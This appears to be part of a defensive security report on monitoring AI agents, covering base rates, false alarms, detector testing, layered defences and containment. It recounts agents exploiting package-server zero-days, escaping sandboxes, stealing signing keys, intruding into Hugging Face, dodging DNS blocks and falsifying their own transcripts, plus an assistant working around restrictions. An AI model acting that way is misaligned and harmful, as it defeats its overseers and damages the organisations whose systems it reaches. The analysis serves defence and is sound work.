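The forty-step run in the cumulative-sum example was 1,470 times as likely under misconduct as under normal work. But if only one run in 10,000 is harmful, the odds of misconduct start at 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by 1,470 gives only a 13% chance that this run is harmful. For every detector, the chance that a flagged run is harmful depends on how rare harmful runs are as well as on the evidence from the run.

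### Rare misconduct and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a month, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector flags 95% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. On average it catches 9.5 of the 10 harmful runs, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. The precision, or share of alarms that are real, is

9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.0094,

which is just under 1%. Staff would have to review about 106 alarms for each real one.

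In general, if *π* is the share of runs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

This is a form of Bayes' theorem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used it to show that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. People tend to overlook *π*, the base rate, when they judge a test by its accuracy. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

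Axelsson considered a small computer site that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson assumed these figures rather than measuring them, but any site where intrusions are rare needs a very low false alarm rate for most alarms to be real. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson compared had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

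For the company with 100,000 runs, catching all ten harmful runs would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Halving the false alarm rate instead would raise it to 1.9%. To reach 50% precision, the company would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500, and to reach 90%, about 1 in 95,000.

In this report, the "false alarm rate" is the share of harmless activity that triggers an alarm, though some people use the term for the share of alarms that are false. By this definition, the company's detector has a false alarm rate of 1%, although 99% of its alarms are false.

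A low base rate also makes a detector that rarely raises an alarm look better than it is. Only about one in 200,000 of the runs this detector does not flag is harmful, but even a broken detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of all runs correctly.

The base rate can differ greatly between workloads. Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's tests used the message board, which is 2% if the total was 60,000. At that base rate, a detector with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate would have had a precision of 66%. The false alarm rate would probably be higher in a hacking test, but an operator should still estimate precision separately for each kind of work.

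### More steps, more chances for a false alarm

Some monitors score each step of a run instead of the run as a whole. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of *n* harmless steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

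A per-step false-alarm rate that is tolerable for short repairs therefore makes the monitor nearly useless for runs that last days. To raise a false alarm in only 1 in 10,500 runs of 1,000 steps, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 10.5 million.

In practice, false alarms tend to come in bursts, so they affect fewer runs than the table suggests. A broken setting may cause twenty in a row and then none for weeks. If every false alarm belonged to a burst of twenty and the average stayed at one per 1,000 steps, only about 5% of 1,000-step runs would contain any. Merging repeated alarms would then save staff a lot of work.

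A published false alarm rate means little without its unit, which could be a step, a run or a day. Axelsson counted ten log records as one event and acknowledged that the choice needed more study. For staff, the most useful figure is probably the number of false alarms per week at the company's usual volume of work.

### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It shows which combinations a detector can achieve, but choosing between them requires knowing how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

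Suppose a missed intrusion costs the company $100,000, and a false alarm costs $50 in staff time and delay. If *p* is the chance that a flagged run is harmful, and an alarm would prevent the whole loss, raising it is worthwhile when

*p* × $100,000 > (1 − *p*) × $50.

This is true whenever *p* is above about 0.05%, so on cost alone the company should accept almost 2,000 false alarms to catch one intrusion. But someone has to review every alarm. Suppose each review takes half an hour and one employee has 160 hours a month for them, enough for 320 reviews. The table compares three invented thresholds, again with 10 harmful runs in 100,000.

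| Threshold | Harmful runs flagged | False alarms | Precision | Monthly cost if staff review every alarm | Harmful runs found with 320 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | $100,000 | 3 |
| Middle | 8 | 100 | 7% | $205,000 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 10 | 38% | $400,500 | 6 |

The low threshold is the cheapest if the company has enough staff, but the worst if it has one employee who picks alarms at random, because about two thirds of the alarms then go unread, including most of the real ones. The company could hire two or three more reviewers, which would cost far less than the missed intrusions. Otherwise it should use the middle threshold or have the employee start with the highest scores, which has much the same effect.

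The best threshold also depends on how bad a miss would be. If a miss cost $5,000, the middle threshold would be the cheapest, at $15,000 a month, even with unlimited staff. An agent that drafts newsletters and an agent that can delete the customer database should therefore have different thresholds, even if they use the same model and detector.

These figures depend on reviewers recognising a real alarm when they read it. Axelsson found no experiments on how well security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings are false. He also cites a 1948 source for the old security lore that an intruder should attack an alarm system during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

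*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies to manage the response. Waiting can help when more evidence will arrive soon and any damage would happen slowly. It would have been a poor choice in the database theft that Sysdig observed, where the agent copied everything in under two minutes.

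OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its staff use raised about seven moderate alerts a day. Members of a safety oversight team and a security incident team reviewed them, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That workload is manageable, but it does not show whether the threshold was right, because OpenAI does not know how many harmful runs scored just below the threshold.

### How test scores mislead

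These calculations require the detection and false alarm rates, which an operator usually has to take from a test. Several common features of tests make detectors look better than they are.

Test results can mislead when the training and test data contain near-copies of the same material. RAS-Eval, the main dataset in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, has about 4,400 sessions but only 80 tasks, or around 55 sessions per task. If researchers split the sessions at random, the detector will have seen almost every test task during training. It can then learn which tasks usually appear in attacked sessions and recognise those tasks by their tools.

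The study measured this effect by testing the same type of neural network on a random split and on a split with no shared tasks. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| What the detector sees | Random split | No shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and argument codes | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| The text of calls and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The 10-point drop for the detector with text may matter more in practice than the 26-point drop the study emphasises for the detector without text, because someone might use the one with text. It ranked an attacked session below a normal one 0.8% of the time on the random split and 10.9% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, almost fourteen times as often.

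Even when the training and test data contained different tasks, both included the same three kinds of RAS-Eval attack, which alter a tool's input, its output or both. Even the stricter scores are therefore little evidence of how well the detector would catch a new kind. Axelsson describes an early example of this problem in tests that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. False alarm rates did not rise, which Axelsson suspected was because the organisers had changed the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless background traffic.

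Another risk is that a detector learns to recognise how the researchers made the synthetic attacks. It can also learn to tell sources apart when harmful and harmless runs come from different ones. The content-aware study reports an AUROC of 0.986 on a combined dataset that included 832 harmless sessions from another agent framework and no attacks from it. A detector could improve its score on this dataset by recognising the framework. The study acknowledges this and does not treat the result as evidence that mixing sources helps.

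The share of harmful runs also affects how good a result looks. In RAS-Eval, 86% of sessions are attacked. At that base rate, the study's best detector by AUROC, which caught 93% of attacks and flagged 7% of normal sessions, has a precision of about 99%. If only 10 in 100,000 runs were harmful, its precision would be 0.13%, and it would raise about 7,100 false alarms.

A poor choice of metric can favour the wrong detector. Another method in the same study had a higher F1 score, 0.972 against 0.958, and caught 97% of attacks, but it flagged 19% of normal sessions. In the company's 100,000 runs, it would catch fewer than 0.5 more harmful runs on average and raise 12,000 more false alarms.

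Most tests are also too small to measure the false alarm rates that matter. The content-aware study reserved a fifth of RAS-Eval's tasks for testing, which left roughly 120 normal sessions, so one false alarm would be a rate of 0.8%. An operator would need about 31,500 independent harmless runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,500.

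Research in this area is often only weakly connected to real-world use. Hossain and colleagues scored the 85 papers they reviewed from 0 to 5 on four aspects of quality. Real-world applicability had the lowest average, 2.9, compared with 4.1 for the clarity of the threat model.

### A detector that cleared nothing

The content-aware study correctly reports a false alarm rate of 66.7% for the detector in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026), but its comparison table wrongly lists that detector as using decision-tree methods. Del Rosario trained a language model with eight billion parameters on 80,851 examples, of which about 35,000 were synthetic records of agents' work.

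The 66.7% false alarm rate comes from a test with only 30 records, half of them harmless. The model could label each record benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 10 of the 15 harmless records malicious and the other five suspicious. With so few records, the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%.

The model labelled nine of the 15 harmful records malicious and the other six suspicious. It never used the label "benign", and it called a larger share of harmless records malicious (67%) than of harmful ones (60%). That difference is too small to mean much in a test of this size, but the test provides no evidence that the model could tell the two apart. Its reported precision of 47% is as high as it is only because half the test records were harmful, and would be lower if harmful records were rarer.

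The same model had answered 74% of questions correctly on a 70-question multiple-choice security test, up from 43% before the extra training. Despite this knowledge of security, it mistook ordinary work for attacks. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model labelled this data exfiltration. It also described routine disk-space monitoring as an attempt to exhaust resources.

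Del Rosario blames the training data, estimating that 90% of it concerned attacks. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the paper does not include a version trained on balanced data. The 90% estimate fits poorly with the paper's breakdown of the data, in which almost 15,000 examples (18%) came from datasets about the general quality of answers.

Del Rosario then tried a longer prompt with two worked examples and a statement that most business work is harmless. One example, labelled benign, was a report workflow with the same three steps as the one the model had mistaken for exfiltration. The results did not change, and the model still did not label any of the records benign. Del Rosario concludes that prompts cannot overcome biased training. A test of one prompt on one model with 30 records is too small to support such a general claim, but it is a good reason not to rely on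 a prompt to fix a detector.

The paper recommends the model for monitoring and alerting, with a person checking its output, and advises against automatic blocking. The model is unsuitable even for that use, because a 66.7% false alarm rate on the company's 100,000 runs would mean about 67,000 false alarms a month.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

*Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper by the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, asks why few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions when it had succeeded in fields such as product recommendation and spam filtering. It argues that intrusion detection is a harder kind of problem. The paper does not rule out machine learning for this purpose, but it advises researchers to give each detector a narrow, clearly defined job.

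Part of their argument is that machine learning works best at recognising things similar to examples it has seen, whereas an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks it has no examples of. This still holds for agents. Researchers can now generate thousands of attacked runs with little effort, which makes it easier to train a detector on known kinds of attack, but those runs contain only the kinds that somebody thought of.

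Sommer and Paxson also stressed that errors matter more in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, while a false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be very expensive. Errors matter at least as much with agents, because they work in large numbers and their runs can be long. A language model can now check alarms before a person does. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and removed 95% of the false ones, the company's precision would rise from just under 1% to about 15%. The improvement would be smaller if the detector and the reviewing model tended to make the same mistakes.

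Another difficulty was what they called the semantic gap. A detector may report that some traffic is unusual, but the analyst needs to know what it means and whether it breaks the site's rules. The gap is smaller for agents, since the record often includes the user's request and the agent's reasons, and a reviewing model can write an explanation. But that explanation can be fluent and wrong, as the comment on disk monitoring by Del Rosario's model was. A detector that only counts tool calls does nothing to narrow the gap.

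Sommer and Paxson's point about the diversity of normal traffic applies more to some agents than to others. The clinic agent that Liu and colleagues used to test TraceAegis follows much the same steps for every patient, so its normal behaviour is probably easier to describe than a large network's. A general-purpose agent's normal behaviour may be harder to describe than a large network's, because the agent can write and run a new program for each task.

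The lack of realistic public data remains a serious obstacle to evaluating detectors. Companies rarely publish agents' transcripts, which can contain customers' emails and passwords. Operators can at least test a detector on their own records.

Sommer and Paxson were less worried about attackers who study a detector to evade it, because doing so took a lot of time and expertise. This part of their argument has aged worst, because an agent can try thousands of variations with little effort, and some of OpenAI's agents tested ways to falsify their own transcripts without any attacker telling them to.

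### A test procedure

The company can avoid many of these problems by testing the detector on its own agents. It should first write down what counts as a harmful run, what the unit of analysis is, and how many false alarms a week staff can handle. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose whichever definitions give the best result.

The next step is to divide the records by time. The company might train the detector on runs from January to June, set the threshold using July's, and test it on runs from August and September without changing the detector or the threshold. Del Rosario also recommends splitting by time, since a random split lets a detector learn from events that came after those it is meant to predict. The later months should include new tasks and tools, and ideally an update to the agent's model. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, unfamiliar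 tools made one detector flag most harmless runs, which a test with only familiar tools would not have shown.

The company should measure detection by holding out whole families of attack from training. For example, it could train the detector without altered tool responses, including reworded versions of the same attack, and then test it on them. It would repeat this for each other family and report every result separately, because an average can hide a family that the detector always misses. Incidents that influenced the detector's design, as the July intrusion influenced OpenAI's current monitor, do not count as held out.

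The company should measure the false alarm rate on real work. It can run the detector on live agents for a few weeks without letting it interrupt them, and have staff judge the alarms. The period should include a month-end, when rare but legitimate jobs run. Staff should also read a random sample of runs that raised no alarm, although this will seldom reveal rare misconduct. If one run in 10,000 is harmful and the detector misses every harmful run, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one.

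Tripwires, such as decoy passwords or planted files that no task requires, can find a detector's misses more efficiently. They can also raise alarms themselves. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. If tripwires expose 20 harmful runs in a year and the main detector had flagged 12 of them, its detection rate for such runs is around 60%, though with so few cases it could be from 36% to 81%. The estimate applies only to agents that go looking for things they do not need. Some agents may also touch a tripwire innocently, for example while searching every file for a date function, so staff still have to read each run that touches one.

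Automated probes test the detector on known cases on a regular schedule. A company might have an agent open a decoy file or try to contact a blocked address that the company owns. It should run probes in an authorised environment, with dummy data, credentials that work nowhere else, a reliable way to stop the test, and written permission from each system's owner. Besides its planned probes, OpenAI is working towards continuous red teaming, in which it would use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems.

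If the detector catches all of 20 independent probes, the company can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 86% of probes of that kind. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 95%, the detector would have to catch 59 in a row. The probes should also test whether an alarm reaches the person on call, and some should run at weekends, when all three of OpenAI's automated alerts went off.

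The company has to keep probe results out of its precision figures. Suppose it uses the middle threshold, with 8 real alarms and 100 false ones a month, and the detector also catches 95 of 100 probes. Counting the caught probes as real alarms would raise the apparent precision from 7% to 51%. For the same reason, working out the precision of OpenAI's coding monitor from its 1,000 moderate alerts requires knowing how many came from staff testing it.

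## Why a new exploit chain can go unnoticed

A company can test its detector only on attacks that someone has already thought of, but it also needs protection from new ones. Behavioural detection has an advantage here because it doesn't require knowledge of the flaw an intruder uses. If someone breaks into the online shop's package server through a zero-day, no signature for the attack exists. But a monitor can still detect the intruder starting a command shell, copying the customer table and sending it to a new address. Intruders also have far more ways into a system than things they want to do once inside, so their actions are easier to list in advance than the flaws.

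### Four conditions

This argument holds only if four things are true:

- The exploit has an effect that reaches a sensor.
- The intruder does not control that sensor.
- The effect differs from normal work.
- The alarm comes before the harm.

If each of these held in 80% of attacks, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41%.

Some exploits leave almost nothing for a sensor to record. For example, exploiting a flaw that makes a server return too much of its memory does not start a program or change a file, so the only trace may be one request among thousands. Other exploits affect devices that have no sensor. According to Cybersecurity Dive, state-sponsored groups have concentrated on devices at the edge of a network, which often lack the detection software that companies install on ordinary computers.

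An exploit may also use a channel that the operator isn't monitoring. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a demonstration by the security company Check Point, in which ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked outgoing web requests but allowed DNS lookups. The researchers used the lookups to send commands in and get results out, and none of this appeared in the conversation. OpenAI deployed a fix on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw.

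A single flaw in the operating system can be enough to give an intruder full control of a machine, and the intruder may then be able to stop the machine's sensor or change what it reports. Even a sensor that has not been tampered with can still pass on false information. METR, for example, found falsified tool results in OpenAI's transcripts.

An exploit whose effect looks like normal work is hard to notice even with perfect records. A server that reads customers' files all day will attract little attention by reading one more. An intruder who knows what normal work looks like can also imitate it.

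How early an alarm has to come depends on the harm. If an intruder is slowly downloading a large archive, an alarm after one minute may protect most of it. But an intruder has stolen a password as soon as they have read it, and an alarm after that can only shorten how long they can use it.

### What the July alarms detected

OpenAI's three recorded alerts concerned a port sweep, an outage and unusual identity activity. None identified the unknown flaws in Artifactory, the package server that the agents had exploited. The port-sweep alert partly supports the case for behavioural detection, because it led responders to the right evaluation before anyone at OpenAI is known to have understood how the agents had become administrators. But the effects that triggered these alerts were conspicuous, and other parts of the intrusion were much harder to notice.

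On 9 July, for example, an agent used a zero-day in how Artifactory stored container images, the templates containers start from, to make the server keep an image made by the agents under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other workload used the image. Until another workload used it, a monitor of running programs would have had nothing to detect, and a network monitor would have recorded only a package server fetching an image. Comparing the stored image with the original would have revealed the change, but that is an integrity check rather than detection of unusual behaviour.

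The first leak from Hugging Face was similarly hard to notice. At 04:38 on 11 July, a specially prepared data file caused a production server to return its own settings, including credentials, through a function that normally shows users the first rows of a dataset. The agents had not yet run any command on the server. They posted the credentials to their message board at 05:04, so defenders would have had to detect the leak and respond within 26 minutes to stop the credentials from spreading.

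A monitor that looked only for unexpected programs would have raised no alarm until the agents ran their first command there at 16:07, eleven and a half hours after the leak. An alarm then could still have prevented a lot of damage, because it would have come more than six hours before the agents used the misconfigured account that gave them access to several clusters, and 46 hours before their last recovered action.

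### Misuse of a trusted package server

A package server such as Artifactory normally fetches, stores and serves files, so a monitor that recorded only connections and file transfers would probably not have flagged the agents when they used it to relay web requests, leave messages and share tools.

Watching for one kind of misuse would not have covered the others. OpenAI describes at least four flaws in Artifactory. One let agents relay requests to outside addresses, another turned an ordinary login into an administrator's, a third allowed the image substitution, and a fourth let agents run their own code on the server. The agents could combine these flaws with exposed passwords and with flaws at other companies.

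The package server still offered some chances for detection. After OpenAI rebuilt it, the first outside page that agents reached was a public bug tracker, at 00:06 on 8 July. An alarm for any destination outside a short list of package registries would have gone off then, three days before the leak from Hugging Face, and could have been set up without knowing about the flaw.

A list of registries would have been less useful on 13 July, when agents placed a harmful software package in someone else's account on an outside storage platform, then had Artifactory fetch it. Artifactory is a package server, so fetching packages is normal for it. The shop's monitor would have the same problem if the shop approved a platform where anyone can publish, because a harmful file could come from an approved address.

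### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

An intruder with a working password may not need another exploit. noze identifies three ways the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems, all of which relied on identities rather than software flaws. The agents posed as one of the company's machines, issued themselves tokens with a stolen signing key, and used an application's permission to change source code.

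A server that receives a valid token normally checks that the signature is genuine and that the account may do what it asks. A stolen token passes both checks. A list of stolen tokens would not help against a thief who has the signing key, because the thief can create new tokens that are genuine and that nobody has reported stolen. On 19 July, agents from another unreleased model at OpenAI recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. They could then create new administrator tokens whenever they needed them. As OpenAI notes, they therefore did not have to keep a hidden program on the server, which is one of the things security teams usually look for.

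Where a stolen credential is used can still reveal the theft. Kaspersky reports that the agents used an internal Hugging Face machine's credentials from an external machine. It recommends alerts for this because the rules are simple to write and cause few false alarms, although the attack has usually passed its early stages by the time an alert fires. These rules don't catch an intruder who uses the credential on the machine it was issued to. Elastic explains that commands run through a compromised server may appear under the name of a legitimate service account.

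The account's actions may also be unusual and still set off no alarm. The agents' use of a forged administrator token on 13 July set off no alarm that OpenAI has reported, but the identity-related calls of 19 July did, possibly because the earlier activity took place inside the package server, while the later calls went to an identity system that the monitoring tool covered. If so, the 13 July activity may have been suspicious enough for an alarm, but no suitable sensor observed it.

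### Elastic's rules and the evidence for them

Elastic matches about 50 of its detection rules to stages of the Hugging Face intrusion and argues that its existing products cover many of the behaviours. Much of this is believable because the later stages used familiar techniques. Agents started command shells on a data-processing server, collected credentials, read stored secrets and created containers with excessive privileges. In passages reproduced by skybrian-links, Hugging Face writes that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws. A rule written to detect human intruders has a good chance of detecting an agent that does the same things.

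Elastic also advises operators not to exempt everything that an approved agent or data-processing program starts. They can suppress alerts for routine activity, such as repeated package installs, but should keep alerts for credential theft and unusual connections, even when the program behind them is trusted.

The mapping is much weaker evidence that the rules would have stopped the attack, because Elastic made it with hindsight. Elastic also doesn't give a false alarm rate. If each of 50 rules wrongly flagged one server in 1,000 on an average day, a company with 1,000 servers would receive about 50 false alarms a day, and a real alert could easily go unread among them.

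The mapping also starts at Hugging Face, so it assigns no rule to the agents' escape through OpenAI's package server, where the unknown flaws gave them internet access. Rules that look for unexpected programs on Hugging Face's servers would have had nothing to detect during the first leak, although Elastic also lists rules for the collection of secrets.

Hugging Face's own tools raised alerts during the intrusion, before anyone had a description of the attack. Those alerts are better evidence that behavioural detection can notice the later stages of a new chain, though they don't show that it would do so early enough. Elastic could provide similar evidence by running its rules, unchanged, on several weeks of normal work and on an intrusion that its staff had not read about.

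### Several layers of detection

An intruder who gets past one detector may not get past the next. Suppose the shop has four detectors, which watch the package server, the agent's machine, outgoing traffic and logins. Each detects 60% of intrusions, and their misses are independent. The chance that all four miss is 0.4⁴, or 2.56%, so the chance that at least one raises an alarm is

1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4%.

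Now suppose all four detectors analyse data from one sensor on the agent's machine. If that sensor records the evidence in 60% of intrusions, and every detector recognises the evidence whenever it is there, each detector still has a 60% detection rate. But they all catch and miss the same intrusions, so the overall rate is also 60%, and three of the four detectors add no coverage.

Most real systems are somewhere in between. If the shared sensor records the evidence in 75% of intrusions and each detector independently flags that evidence 80% of the time, each detector again catches 60%. Together they catch about 74.9%. Adding more detectors cannot raise this above 75%, but a second, independent sensor can.

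Several things that layers commonly share can break their independence.

| Shared by the layers | How they can fail together |
|---|---|
| A machine or operating system | An intruder who takes full control of it can affect every sensor running there |
| An administrator's password | One theft gives access to several controls |
| A list of trusted services | Every detector ignores the package server |
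| A way of reading data | The same encoding hides a password from both the traffic scanner and the log scanner |
| A person on call | One mistaken judgement dismisses all the alarms |

The July events included most of these. Agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, used Artifactory to bypass a network control, and encoded stolen data in a way that a plain scan could not detect. The person on call can matter as much as any sensor. If all alarms from the four independent detectors went to someone who acted on 60% of real intrusions, the chance of a response would fall from 97.4% to 58%.

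OpenAI now calls for multiple independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation, and says "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust." An operator can check for independence with test attacks. If two detectors each miss 40% of the attacks and are independent, only 16% of the attacks should get past both. If 35% get past both, the detectors probably share a weakness, which the operator should find before buying a third.

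Extra layers also produce more false alarms. Four independent detectors that each flag 1% of harmless runs will together flag 3.9% of them. When real intrusions are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the real ones.

### Cohen's result

The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that can copy itself, possibly in altered form, into other programs.

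The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists, one that always returns a correct result, and derives a contradiction. Someone could write a program that runs this detector on its own code and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, the program never spreads, so the result is wrong. If the detector classifies it as harmless, the program spreads, so that result is also wrong.

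The result rules out a detector that is always right and always reaches an answer. It does not show that any particular virus is undetectable, or that practical detectors must fail often. A detector that is allowed false alarms can flag the program constructed in the proof. A detector that flags every program never misses a virus, but it is useless in practice.

Cohen's proof also concerns predicting what a program could do, whereas a runtime monitor often has the easier task of establishing what a program has just done. A network gateway can check whether a connection goes to an approved address without predicting anything about the program that opened it. Deciding whether an approved connection serves a harmful purpose is much harder, but the proof about viruses does not settle that question. The failures of July 2026 had more ordinary causes, such as excessive trust in the package server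 and alarms that led to no action, and most of them could have been fixed.

### How often attackers use new flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers for Google, counts a vulnerability as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was publicly available. It recorded 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024, according to TechInformed. The group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) shows that the average rose from eight zero-days a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

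These are minimum figures. Every zero-day in the group's 2025 data now has a patch, so the count excludes flaws that attackers are using and nobody else has found. In those cases, both signatures and behavioural detection have failed.

Attackers have also begun to use AI to develop new exploits. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this. In July, OpenAI's agents found and used several zero-days without an outside attacker directing them.

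The security company VulnCheck examined 1,061 publicly recorded flaws discovered with AI and found evidence that 14 of them, or 1.3%, had been exploited, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* gives a rate of 1.4% for vulnerabilities in general, so those discovered with AI were no more likely to be exploited. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concludes that, for now, AI helps defenders strengthen software more than it helps attackers find flaws first.

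That conclusion is reasonable for published flaws but says less about secret ones. An attacker who uses AI to find a flaw has no reason to report it or explain how they found it. Public records also undercount defenders' discoveries because, as Markovic explains, the records have no standard label for AI involvement, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without publishing them.

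The AI-found flaws in Google's data tend to be serious. Half of them let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google's researchers attribute the difference largely to the kinds of software that people ask AI to examine, so it does not show that AI is especially good at finding dangerous flaws.

Defenders now have less time to react to many vulnerabilities. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. That is still about 116 of the 495 vulnerabilities newly exploited in the half-year, or 19 a month. This is higher than Google's 11 a month partly because VulnCheck includes attacks on the day of publication, when a patch may already exist.

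Some attacks begin much sooner than the median. An AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a blogger whose agents found a flaw before its public patch "just by knowing roughly what it was about". This is one person's experience, but it suggests that even a vague warning can help an attacker.

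Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth in exploitation comes from vulnerabilities that were already public. The monthly average of all exploited vulnerabilities rose by about seven, from about 10.6 to 17.6. If these totals include zero-days, then zero-days account for about three of the seven, and the figures only narrowly support the researchers' claim. Faster patching and quickly written signatures could help with the other four.

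### Limiting the damage without an alarm

Cohen also observed that a virus cannot spread between systems that share no information. Few useful agents can work in complete isolation, but a company can limit what an agent can reach, and those limits apply even if no monitor notices an attack. OpenAI says it designed its new research environment assuming that a workload, a supporting service or a whole machine may be compromised, including through an unknown flaw.

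OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers and restrict access to the real one underneath. This requirement alone would not have stopped the two agents that took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes in July. A network control outside the virtual machine blocked one of the agents until that agent found the route through Artifactory.

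The changes to shared services are therefore probably more important. OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services. It also limits network access for high-risk workloads at two separate layers, the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, and the workloads must not be able to change these limits. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

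OpenAI is restricting outbound connections to approved destinations and forbids high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly. Some of these workloads can use stored copies of web pages when a task needs them. The shop could do something similar with its package server. A separate system would copy approved packages to the server each night, and all other outside connections would be blocked. The coding agent could still install packages, but an intruder who took over the server would have no direct way to send the customer table out. A developer who needed a new package might have to wait a day.

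Kaspersky suggests a simpler option for companies that cannot block everything by default. These companies can force all DNS lookups through their own server and refuse lookups for public services that attackers often misuse, such as text-sharing sites. This is better than unrestricted access, but OpenAI's agents switched to another service when they found one blocked. A list of approved destinations would therefore offer much stronger protection.

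Narrow credentials limit what an intruder can do after stealing them. At Hugging Face, one agent obtained temporary credentials that let it read information about a single machine and the container it had compromised there. When it tried to list other parts of the system and read their secrets, the system denied the requests. These limits applied whether or not anyone had noticed the agent. By contrast, Kaspersky reports that a single stored object at Hugging Face contained 136 keys, so one successful read could expose all of them.

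Narrow permissions prevent harm only if they restrict the action that causes it. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared Artifactory login from new workloads. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous tokens that were valid for a year but failed to gain administrator rights with them. They became administrators of the rebuilt server on 13 July, when they used another flaw to steal its signing key. The restriction delayed them by nearly four days but did not protect Hugging Face, because agents could already relay requests to the internet without administrator rights.

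Short-lived credentials have a similar limit. If the shop's database password expires after an hour, a thief who finds it in an old log cannot use it. But stealing the key that issues new passwords would let the thief keep making them, so the company has to store that key where an agent's machine cannot read it.

These barriers can also contain unknown flaws, and OpenAI's report describes the new design but gives no test results. Some agents also need access that would let them do harm. For example, an agent that answers customers' emails has to send messages outside the company. The shop can let it reply only to people who have written first, and give it only the records of the customer it is answering. A fraudster who writes from a customer's hijacked account could still receive that customer's data, but not other customers' data.

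## Acting on an alarm

An alarm helps only if someone responds in time, whereas access limits work even when nobody notices an attack. Suppose a monitor flags the online shop's coding agent at 02:10 on a Sunday for reading the customer table and then contacting an address the shop has never used. The agent may be sending customers' details to a thief, or it may be testing a new delivery service, as a developer asked it to on Friday.

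### Five possible responses

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log it for later | A few minutes of reading on Monday | The harm continues all weekend |
| Ask a person | Someone loses sleep | The harm continues until that person answers, unless the agent has to wait |
| Block one action | One step of the task fails | The agent may find another route |
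| Suspend the run | The task finishes late, perhaps with a database half changed | Other agents involved carry on |
| Stop a whole class of runs | Many teams lose hours of work | Little further harm, if the class includes every agent involved |

Blocking a single action is often not enough. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the unintended actions it reported in October to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. If the shop's agent responds to a block by trying another route to the same address, the shop should suspend the agent.

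Staff need time to check an alarm, and the agent can either keep running or wait while they do. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *r* the damage a real incident does per minute, and *c* the cost of pausing harmless work for a minute. Pausing during the check is worthwhile when

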